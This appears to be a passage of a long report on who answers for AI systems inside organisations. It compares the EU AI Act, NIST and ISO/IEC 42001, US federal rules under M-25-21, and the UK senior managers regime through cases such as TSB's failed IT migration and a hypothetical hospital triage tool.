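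None of this money goes to rejected applicants. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

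The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not at fault, and lets courts presume a defect if a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but it would do little for an applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected. That applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, usually in a claim against the retailer.

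### What applies now and what waits

The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 14, 17, 26 and 27 now apply to hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which Article 27 does not cover, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

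The EU did not postpone the requirement for a declaration of conformity or the right to an explanation of individual decisions, but both depend on the definition of a high-risk system, so they will probably have little effect before the new dates. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, the right to an explanation requires a deployer to describe the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The retailer could perhaps comply by telling an applicant that they scored 54 and needed 60, without saying who chose 60 as the threshold.

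The EU agreed to the delay because several countries were late in setting up their regulators and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay leaves most of those demands in place. The gaps also remain, because the amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

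Until December 2027, the retailer must obey the GDPR and the Act's bans, such as the one on using AI to infer emotions in the workplace. It must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The EU weakened this duty in July, and under the new text companies need not guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which come with a code of practice, already apply to the companies that develop those models.

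For software already on sale, the wait could be much longer. A high-risk system that goes on the market before the new rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. The exemption applies to operators, so it covers the retailer as well as the vendor. A tool first sold in November 2027 could run for years without the overseer that Article 26 requires. Frequent software updates should end many of these exemptions, but the rule gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

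### The person medical device law requires

EU medical device law also uses declarations of conformity, but it requires manufacturers to appoint someone with continuing duties. Under Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance" with expertise in medical devices. That person must ensure that the company properly checks devices before release, keeps the technical documents and declaration up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. The manufacturer gives the person's name to the authorities when it registers, and may not disadvantage them for doing the job properly.

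That protection is valuable because a compliance officer who delays a launch costs the company money. At Uber, the safety manager was also responsible for keeping the test cars running.

The role is still narrower than ownership. The person ensures that the company follows the rules, but need not decide what the product does or have the power to cancel it. The requirement also applies only to the manufacturer. If a hospital uses diagnostic software on the wrong patients, neither law requires it to name whoever approved that use.

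From August 2028, manufacturers of many AI-based medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and the medical device rules. They will already have a named person for the device rules and could give that person the AI Act's duties as well. The maker of a hiring tool will need a signatory but won't have to give anyone comparable duties after signing.

### The case for addressing organisations

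Placing duties on the organisation has practical advantages. A retailer can pay a fine or redesign its hiring process, and will still exist after the manager who bought the tool has left. Withnell gave up his branch months before Robodebt went national, but the Australian government remained to pay the refunds. A duty on the company also makes it harder to escape a fine by blaming one employee. The Act also covers organisations from global banks to family shops, so detailed rules about who must hold which job would suit some of them badly.

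The Act does require a deployer to assign oversight to specific people. If the tool turned out to have rejected many qualified women, the retailer's files would probably show which recruiters oversaw it, what training they had received and that they had authority to override it. The Act requires no similar record of who chose the tool or set the cut-off. The recruiters would be the easiest people to blame, as Vasquez was after the Uber crash, although they had less control over the outcome than she did.

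The EU could reduce this risk by requiring every deployer to record who approved a system and who can change its settings, and to show regulators that record on request. This would not require fining individuals, so the company would still pay any fine. Public bodies already have to describe their internal governance under Article 27, so they would add a name to an existing form. The retailer, which doesn't have to fill in that form, would have to start a new record.

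## NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for US agencies

The AI Act is law, but many organisations, especially outside the EU, manage their use of AI with voluntary frameworks. Two of the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that auditors can certify a company against. Organisations that follow either one have to assign responsibility for AI, but they don't have to name a person who answers for each system. A memorandum that binds US federal agencies comes closer to requiring this.

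### What NIST asks for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve under each. Five of these affect who answers for a system:

- Govern 2.1: the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and makes them clear to its staff.
- Govern 2.3: executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI.
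- Govern 3.2: policies define and distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems or oversee them.
- Map 3.5: the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
- Manage 2.4: the organisation assigns responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

Govern 2.3 sensibly makes executives responsible, since they can usually change or stop a system. But "executive leadership" may be a dozen people, and a single sentence in a policy could make them jointly responsible for every AI system the organisation runs. People with documented roles under Govern 2.1 may also have little say in important decisions. For example, an analyst may be responsible for measuring a lending model's error rate but have no say in whether that rate is acceptable.

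Manage 2.4 is the most demanding of the five, because it requires someone to know that switching the system off is their job. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST lets organisations choose which categories to apply, so an organisation that skips Manage 2.4 can still truthfully say it uses the framework. NIST is now revising the 2023 text, so the wording may change.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

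ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its work with AI (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023).

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles", but lets the organisation decide which roles are relevant. Top management must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. A compliance manager could do both without having authority over any AI tool.

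The standard's control A.3.2 also covers defining and allocating AI roles. Vanta, which sells compliance software, says in its *Introduction to ISO 42001* that under the accompanying guidance, organisations should define these roles according to their own needs. An organisation can even exclude a control if it documents why, for example because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. NIST matches its outcome on documented roles to clause 5.3 and to this guidance, so one role chart could serve both frameworks.

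Clause 6.1.3 comes closer to assigning ownership. It requires the organisation to obtain approval from "the designated management" for its plan to treat AI risks and for accepting the risks that remain. Accepting the remaining risks is one of the decisions above the loop, and the clause requires someone to make it. But the clause does not prevent the designated management from being a committee, and ISO/IEC define even top management as a "person or group of people".

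A certificate therefore shows that the company has a process for assigning responsibility, but a customer would still have to ask who can turn off a particular tool.

### A hospital where nobody can switch off the triage tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses AI to score arriving patients by urgency. It has an AI policy signed by the hospital's chief executive, an AI committee that meets monthly, and a chart of roles. According to the chart, nurses check each score, the IT department runs the software, a quality manager looks after the AI management system, and the committee is responsible for AI risk.

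A software update makes the tool underrate chest pain. The nurses notice and start overriding its scores. The senior nurse asks IT to switch the tool off, but IT acts only on clinical instructions. The head of emergency medicine believes the decision belongs to the committee, which approved the tool and next meets in 20 days. If the tool underrates four patients a day and the nurses catch three of them, 20 patients will have waited too long by the time the committee meets.

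Most of the hospital's paperwork is in order. It has documented its roles (Govern 2.1), its chief executive has taken responsibility in the policy (Govern 2.3), and it has a process for nurses to oversee the scores (Map 3.5). Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management has assigned the two jobs in clause 5.3, and the committee accepted the remaining risk when it approved the tool. Clause 5.3 does not cover who can shut the tool down, though an alert auditor might well ask.

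The hospital fails Manage 2.4, so NIST did address the problem. A hospital that took this outcome seriously would have found the gap before the update. But it could also have met the wording by making IT responsible for deactivating the tool on the committee's instructions. Everyone's responsibilities would then have been assigned and understood, but the tool would still have run for 20 days.

Nobody in this hospital passes all four tests of ownership. The nurses have the information but can't stop the tool, IT can stop it but has no authority to decide, and the committee has the authority but doesn't hear about the problem in time. The hospital could fix this by putting the head of emergency medicine in charge of the tool, with the power to suspend it at any hour, weekly figures on overrides, and a duty to explain those decisions to the medical director. It would also need enough nurses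 on each shift to triage without the software, or the power to suspend it would be hard to use.

Guidance written for health care doesn't always go this far. *Roles and responsibilities*, from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), gives overall responsibility to the organisation's management and recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as a useful tool for leaders. In 2024 HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certification is common in health care, drafted a stricter requirement that organisations formally assign human accountability for the actions, outputs and decisions of the AI systems they deploy. The hospital's chart would not meet this requirement, because it assigns people to check scores and run software but makes nobody accountable for what the tool does overall.

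### One text for a two-person firm and a ministry

The wording is open because the standard has to suit very different organisations. ISO/IEC intend it for any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature", and their definition of an organisation includes a sole trader. In a firm of two people, both know who can turn off the chatbot, so requiring a separate risk officer would be unnecessary. A ministry may run hundreds of systems, with policy, software and contracts handled by different branches, so a rule that suited the small firm would probably be useless there. The standard is also voluntary and has to attract users, and companies can ignore it if it makes them reorganise.

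Guidance for a single sector can be more specific than an ISO/IEC standard, which has to suit organisations all over the world. The College of Policing's *Suggested roles and responsibilities*, written for police in England and Wales, names the chief constable, because a chief constable heads almost every force there. The chief constable authorises the purchase and use of AI tools and is "responsible and accountable" for them.

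That is a good reason not to specify a job title, but it doesn't explain why the standard doesn't require a person at all. If it required organizations to record, for each AI system, one person who can stop it and must answer for it, the two-person firm could comply in a few minutes. The ministry would find this harder, mostly because it would have to settle questions its branches had been avoiding. HITRUST's draft doesn't specify a job title either.

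### A signature for each high-impact use

The US government has tried something similar across agencies of very different sizes. On 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum officials usually call M-25-21, set binding rules for how federal agencies use AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf.

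Under the memorandum, each agency had 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. In large agencies this must be a senior executive, and in small ones someone at grade 14 or above on the 15-grade federal pay scale. The chief AI officer promotes the use of AI, advises the head of the agency, keeps an inventory of AI uses and sets up the processes for managing risky ones. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the agency's deputy head, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair.

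The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as credit and jobs. Before using it, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk and sign. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal. It must safely stop any use that doesn't comply.

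Vought wants agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs ran the hospital with the triage tool. The tool would count as high-impact, so the department would need an individual's signature and a plan for discontinuing the tool if it performed badly. The signer would pass the first test of ownership and, because of the independent review, part of the third. The memorandum doesn't expressly give the signer the power to switch the tool off on a Friday night, so that would depend on the plan.

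Only the chief AI officer may waive one of these safeguards, and may not delegate the decision. The officer must assess the particular system and find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer then reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and reviews it every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as the law allows, or state that it has no waivers.

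This makes waivers easier to trace to a person than almost any other decision above the loop described so far. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the official who can waive a safeguard must also promote AI. Uber's safety manager had a similar conflict. Publishing the waivers should help, because outsiders can then question them. National Law Review reports that the National Archives goes further by allowing its chief AI officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

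The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the rules on high-impact uses. Its definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so the memorandum, like Australia's policy, probably wouldn't cover a scheme such as Robodebt.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use and said it complied.

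NASA said its single high-impact use had the right guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered the reporters nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them.

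Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant seldom decides anybody's rights. But each agency chooses its own classifications, and it would have to do the extra work that a high-impact classification requires. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general concluded in September 2026 that it needed better classifications for such uses and an AI governance board. Large agencies should have had a board by July 2025.

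Waivers were rare. FedScoop found that most inventories did not mention them, and its one example of a waiver in use came from the Department of Energy. That waiver let Los Alamos National Laboratory skip the independent review of a document search tool, even though the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers if they can relabel systems as not high-impact.

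The memorandum appears to still be in force in December 2026. Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal government, and he wants agencies to use more AI in hiring. On 27 August, he told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that the memorandum takes precedence over his own guidance.

Kupor's guidance gives agencies a way to avoid the signature. If an official independently reviews an application and decides on that basis, the AI's output is generally not a "principal basis" for the decision. The tool then isn't high-impact, and nobody has to sign to accept its risks. Instead, an official documents why the tool falls outside the category, using model wording from Kupor that has a blank for the official's "name/title". Any official named this way has vouched for the reviewers without accepting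 the tool's risks.

Kupor anticipates rubber-stamping. If officials approve the AI's recommendations without checking the underlying record, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact, regardless of its procedures. Cigna's doctors would have failed this test. But each agency applies the test to itself, and the experiments with doctors suggest that even people who look at the evidence can be swayed by wrong advice. Proper review also takes staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A department in that position can't credibly claim that human review keeps its tools out of the high-impact category.

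### Who owns AI inside organisations

Companies don't have to publish inventories like these, so the evidence on how they assign responsibility comes mainly from surveys. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (July 2026) compiles several. BSI is Britain's national standards body and sells certification and training for ISO/IEC 42001, which the report recommends. The figures below come from BSI's own 2025 survey, a study by the research company Foundry and the AI Company Data Initiative, which collects data on companies' use of AI.

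| Indicator | Share | Who was covered |
|---|---|---|
| Board or committee oversees AI | 40% | 3,000 companies (AI Company Data Initiative) |
| Human oversight policies for AI systems | 12% | 3,000 companies (AI Company Data Initiative) |
| AI steering committee or task force, or plans for one | 83% | 662 IT leaders and 249 business users (Foundry) |
| Formal approval process for AI | 53% | 662 IT leaders and 249 business users (Foundry) |
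| AI governance programme | 24% | Over 850 business leaders in eight countries (BSI) |
| Chief executives who say they are primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk | 31% | Over 850 business leaders in eight countries (BSI) |

The report gives only short labels for these indicators, not the wording of the questions, which matters for some of them. The 83% includes companies that only intend to set up a committee as well as those that have one. The 31% could be a share of either the chief executives or everyone surveyed. The samples differ too much to compare the rows closely, but in the one set of companies with both figures, oversight by a board or committee was more than three times as common as a policy on human oversight.

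None of the indicators measures whether each AI system has a named owner. The closest is the share of organisations with a dedicated person or team responsible for AI compliance, which was 41% among those less than five years old and 63% among older ones. "Person or team" has the same ambiguity as the frameworks, and someone responsible for compliance may have no power over what a system does.

BSI found companies using four main arrangements: a chief AI officer, a wider remit for an existing executive, a cross-departmental council, or ownership by individual business units. It saw little evidence that any of these works better than the others or prevents more failures. It still concludes that having a named person in control brings clarity, which is plausible but goes beyond its data. BSI also acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a dedicated AI executive. It is less careful in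 its certification brochure, *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability*, where it promises "traceability and accountability for every AI system", which is more than clause 5.3 can deliver.

Paul Noon, an emeritus professor who advises British boards on AI, writes in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (2026) that the lack of a named owner is one of the three problems he meets most often when boards ask him to review their governance. Many of these organisations have an AI policy, but nobody there could say without checking who would answer for a particular system if it caused harm. This is one adviser's experience, without figures, and boards that ask for a review may have more problems than most. Noon recommends naming an accountable person for each entry in the organisation's list of AI tools and reviewing the list on a fixed schedule.

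## Britain's senior managers regime: a named person in finance

For most British organisations, Noon's advice to name an accountable person is optional. Banks have had to do something similar since 7 March 2016, when the Senior Managers and Certification Regime came into force. It now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. The regime applies to all of a bank's business, so a bank that automates its lending must still have a senior person who answers for that lending. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, enforces the regime alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

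### How a bank assigns responsibility

The regulators keep a list of senior management functions, such as chief executive and chief risk officer. Before someone takes one of these posts, the bank must check that they are fit for it and get the regulators' approval. It also submits a statement of responsibilities, setting out what that person will answer for. The bank draws up a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are visible. If an executive runs an area that no other function covers, a catch-all function called "other overall responsibility" brings them into the regime.

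From then on, the senior manager has a personal duty to take reasonable steps to make sure their area complies with the regulators' rules. They can delegate work, but they still answer for it. The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as those who approve the use of a trading algorithm. The bank itself must certify each year that these staff are fit for their jobs.

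If the hypothetical lender that raised its cut-off were a bank, the manager who made the change might be too junior to need regulatory approval for the role, but the executive in charge of lending would have a statement of responsibilities dated before the 600 refusals. A regulator could ask that executive what they had done to check the new cut-off. The executive would pass the first and fourth tests of ownership, because the bank had named them in advance and they had to answer to someone. Whether they passed the other two would depend on how much power and information the bank gave them.

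A regulator cannot punish a senior manager for a bad outcome alone. Under the main statutory test, it must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A regulator can also act against a manager who breaches a conduct rule, one of which requires managers to take reasonable steps. Neither route requires proof of dishonesty. The government planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

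The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators punished very few of the people who had run the failed banks. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A written statement of responsibilities makes it harder for a manager to blame a collective decision. The duty to take reasonable steps weakens a claim of ignorance, because a regulator can ask what the manager did to find out.

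### TSB's failed migration

The most instructive case for AI is TSB's move to a new computer platform, although the project did not use AI. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it onto Sabadell's technology. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to build and run the new platform.

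TSB moved its customers over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch systems. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million of TSB's roughly 5.2 million customers and lasted until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress (Financial Planning Today, *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*).

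In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. The Bank of England's announcement gives both figures.

The bank's fine was almost 600 times as large as Abarca's, which the PRA based on his income. It started with 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the tax year before the failure, then took off 30% because he settled. He paid about five and a half weeks' gross income. The penalty fell on someone who had run the project, whereas the cost of the bank's fine ultimately fell on TSB's owner, Sabadell.

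Abarca came close to being an owner. The bank's responsibilities map made him accountable for building and carrying out the migration, and its risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would destabilise the bank. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery. He had also been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date of November 2017, so he had real influence over its timing.

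Abarca also had information about the migration's risks. TSB had moved a few services early, including cash machines and its mobile app, and they had run into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects that caused them. SABIS was also relying on 85 subcontractors with whom TSB had no contract, and acknowledged that TSB might not be able to see the risks they posed. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the migration.

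### The supplier's letter

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca confirming that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS told him "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It had asked its four most critical subcontractors for written confirmation only the day before, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback of running a copy of the Lloyds system. Most of these assurances came with caveats about work still to do.

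Abarca attested on 17 April that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on SABIS's confirmation. SABIS's letter was in an online data room, but TSB left it out of the board's papers, which included a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. The board therefore relied on a single paragraph from Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied partly on its subcontractors.

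The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on the letter, which partly stated what SABIS expected to happen. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' answers. The remaining tests finished on 17 April, but he did not ask for an updated confirmation. The subcontractors' contracts complied with the PRA's rules, but the bank also had to supervise the work. This mattered more because TSB would have almost no chance of going back to the Lloyds system after the migration.

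The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position and contributed to the disruption. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The reasonableness standard leaves room for judgement, since two competent executives could reasonably take different precautions. Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined whether the PRA had applied it correctly.

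TSB had a risk department, internal auditors and consultants who produced more than 40 reports, and its board saw opinions from the risk department and the auditors before approving the move. Neither this governance nor having a named person prevented the failure. But because there was a named person, the regulator could examine what that person had done about a particular risk without first spending years working out whose job it was.

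### What this means for buying AI

Suppose the lender's head of lending buys a credit-scoring tool from a vendor that built it on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor writes that it has tested the tool for errors and bias and expects it to work well on the lender's customers. If the regulators applied the reasoning in the TSB case, the head of lending would have to do more than file that letter.

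The head of lending would need to find out which tests the vendor had finished, what data it had used and what it had found. They would also need to know whether the vendor had tested the underlying model itself or was repeating the developer's claims, because the lender has no contract with that developer, just as TSB had none with SABIS's subcontractors. If the vendor updated the tool, or the tool began refusing good customers, the head of lending would have to ask again. The board should also see the vendor's caveats, as well as the executive's conclusion that the tool was ready.

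SABIS could finish its tests and report whether the platform had passed, but an AI vendor may have no explanation for why its tool refused a particular applicant. The lender can still run old applications through the tool and compare its refusals with the borrowers' repayment records. It can also start with small loans and keep the old system available. If the vendor will not allow even basic testing, it may be reasonable not to buy the tool.

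The government can also bring major technology suppliers under the financial regulators' direct supervision by designating them "critical third parties". In April 2026 the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation would give regulators a view of a supplier that no single bank has, but banks would keep their own responsibilities.

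### Guidance on AI in 2026

The regime does not require a bank to make a particular senior manager responsible for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that firms must work this out for themselves. A bank could choose its chief operating officer, its chief risk officer or the head of each business that uses AI. It could also split the responsibility, as TSB split outsourcing between Abarca and another senior manager. TSB had written down the split, so it was still clear who answered for SABIS.

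On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance, according to Addleshaw Goddard. In the report, MPs asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI.

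The replies came out in April. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA pointed to a review then in progress and a 2024 update on how its existing rules apply to AI. The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". It cited its 2023 principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models, which it had written partly with AI in mind.

Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the FCA, led the review and published the results in July. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have as AI becomes more autonomous and considers how well the senior managers regime would work in each.

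| Person's role | What the AI does | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works well, but the person may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight gets harder |
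| Observer | Acts within set limits while the person monitors | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

The approver, who authorises every action, is in the loop, and the observer is on it. Mills therefore expects difficulties even with a person in the loop, which fits what happened at Cigna. The table describes the people who work with the AI. The senior manager who answers for the system may be several levels above them and see only summaries.

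No firm that took part in the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but several respondents wanted to know what "reasonable steps" would involve for more autonomous AI. Mills accepted that, without guidance, regulators could struggle to identify who was responsible in practice for the results of AI decisions. The regulator could still find a name in the bank's statements of responsibilities, but it would be harder to establish whether that person had enough control to have acted differently.

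Mills recommended that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous systems and clarify how its accountability rules apply to them. A&O Shearman expected the regime itself to stay the same (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). In its response to the review, the FCA called its reliance on the regime critical to keeping pace with AI.

In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and a programme in which firms test AI with the regulator. In November it added a web page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

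The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. Its position on accountability has not changed. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) describes a reminder that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

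### When has a manager done enough?

A senior manager who reads that reminder knows who is responsible but not what to do. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October publication does little to clarify what regulators expect. Other lawyers had already warned in January that gaps in the rules could leave senior managers liable for AI failures, as Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*.

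An agent might move customers' savings between accounts 50,000 times a day to get them better interest rates. The executive responsible cannot read every transfer, and nobody can fully trace how the model chose each one. Staff could check 500 a day, or 1%, but the executive has no official figure to compare that with. The executive must also decide how many complaints should trigger a shutdown, and whether the agent may run overnight with nobody watching. Executives who get this wrong may find out only when a regulator publishes its decision, which took five years in Abarca's case.

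The consultancy PA Consulting is less worried. Its *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves and already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. Banks have long used mathematical models that few of their executives could have built. The TSB case supports this view, because the PRA expected Abarca to notice that some of the assurances were predictions and to ask for evidence, but did not expect him to inspect SABIS's code.

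There is also a case for waiting. In November 2025 the trade body UK Finance (2025) argued that regulators should not issue guidance too early and should concentrate on specific points of real uncertainty. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, so a list of approved tests could soon be out of date. Managers might also treat such a list as all they had to do.

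But saying nothing more also makes enforcement harder for regulators. To punish a manager, they must show what a reasonable person in the same post would have done, which is difficult when the industry has no settled practice for supervising AI agents. As well as worrying careful managers, vague expectations may therefore help careless ones avoid punishment.

The TSB decision already shows fairly well how to question a supplier. It helps much less with deciding how far to let a system act alone, so new guidance would be most useful there, and it would not depend on which model a bank used. The FCA could say what a manager must be able to measure before an agent handles customers' money, and how quickly the manager must be able to stop it. It could also confirm that if a manager cannot get good evidence about a system, the reasonable step is to restrict it or leave it switched off.

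### Few sanctions, and a lighter approval process

The regulators have publicly sanctioned only a small number of people under the regime in its first ten years. The best known is Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a fine of about £1.1 million for misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct. Abarca's case is a better guide for someone running an AI system because it concerned how he managed his area, but one settled case is weak evidence of how later cases will turn out.

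A low number of sanctions could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators rarely pursue them. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, most of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. That is encouraging, but firms have an obvious reason to answer their regulator positively, and a survey of opinions cannot show whether they now make fewer serious mistakes.

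Mills argues that personal accountability could discourage firms from racing to adopt AI and treating fines as a cost of doing business. This is plausible, since executives care about their careers and published decisions name them. The financial penalty alone may not deter them much if a serious failure costs a senior manager less than six weeks' income.

The government and regulators want to make the regime less burdensome. A senior manager now needs the regulators' approval before taking up a post. Under the proposals described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), firms could fill some of these posts by notifying the regulators instead. The firm would still have to assess whether the person was fit for the job, and the person would have the same duties as any other senior manager. Where approval was still necessary, the regulators would have two months to decide instead of three.

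These changes would keep the named person and the duty to take reasonable steps, but remove an outside check on some appointments. Their effect on AI depends on which posts the regulators choose. If a firm only had to notify regulators when it appointed the executive in charge of technology, no regulator would have to consider beforehand whether that person knew enough to challenge an AI vendor. Approval also has limits, because regulators mostly assess a person's fitness before they start. Abarca had been in his post for two and a half years when he accepted SABIS's letter.

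## AI agents in companies and Singapore's framework

The FCA's warning about AI agents was mainly about finance, but companies in many industries now use agents to write software, answer customers and pay staff. A manager gives an agent a goal and permissions, and the agent then takes many steps without anyone approving each one. Setting the goal and permissions is therefore a decision above the loop, even if it feels to the manager like an ordinary instruction.

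Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The head of customer service tells it to resolve each complaint within a day at the lowest cost, and lets it read orders, email customers and refund up to $100. If the agent handles 2,000 complaints a day and each takes ten steps, it takes 20,000 steps a day. If employees spent ten seconds checking each step, they would need about 56 hours a day. That is full-time work for seven people, and paying them would use up much of the money the shop hoped to save.

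The lender's scoring software made one kind of decision, and its manager could see the cut-off. The shop's agent also works out which steps to take, so the head of customer service can't list them beforehand. A survey by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group and *MIT Sloan Management Review* found that 10% of companies let agents make decisions, a share expected to reach 35% within three years (BCG, 2025).

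### How Singapore limits what an agent can do

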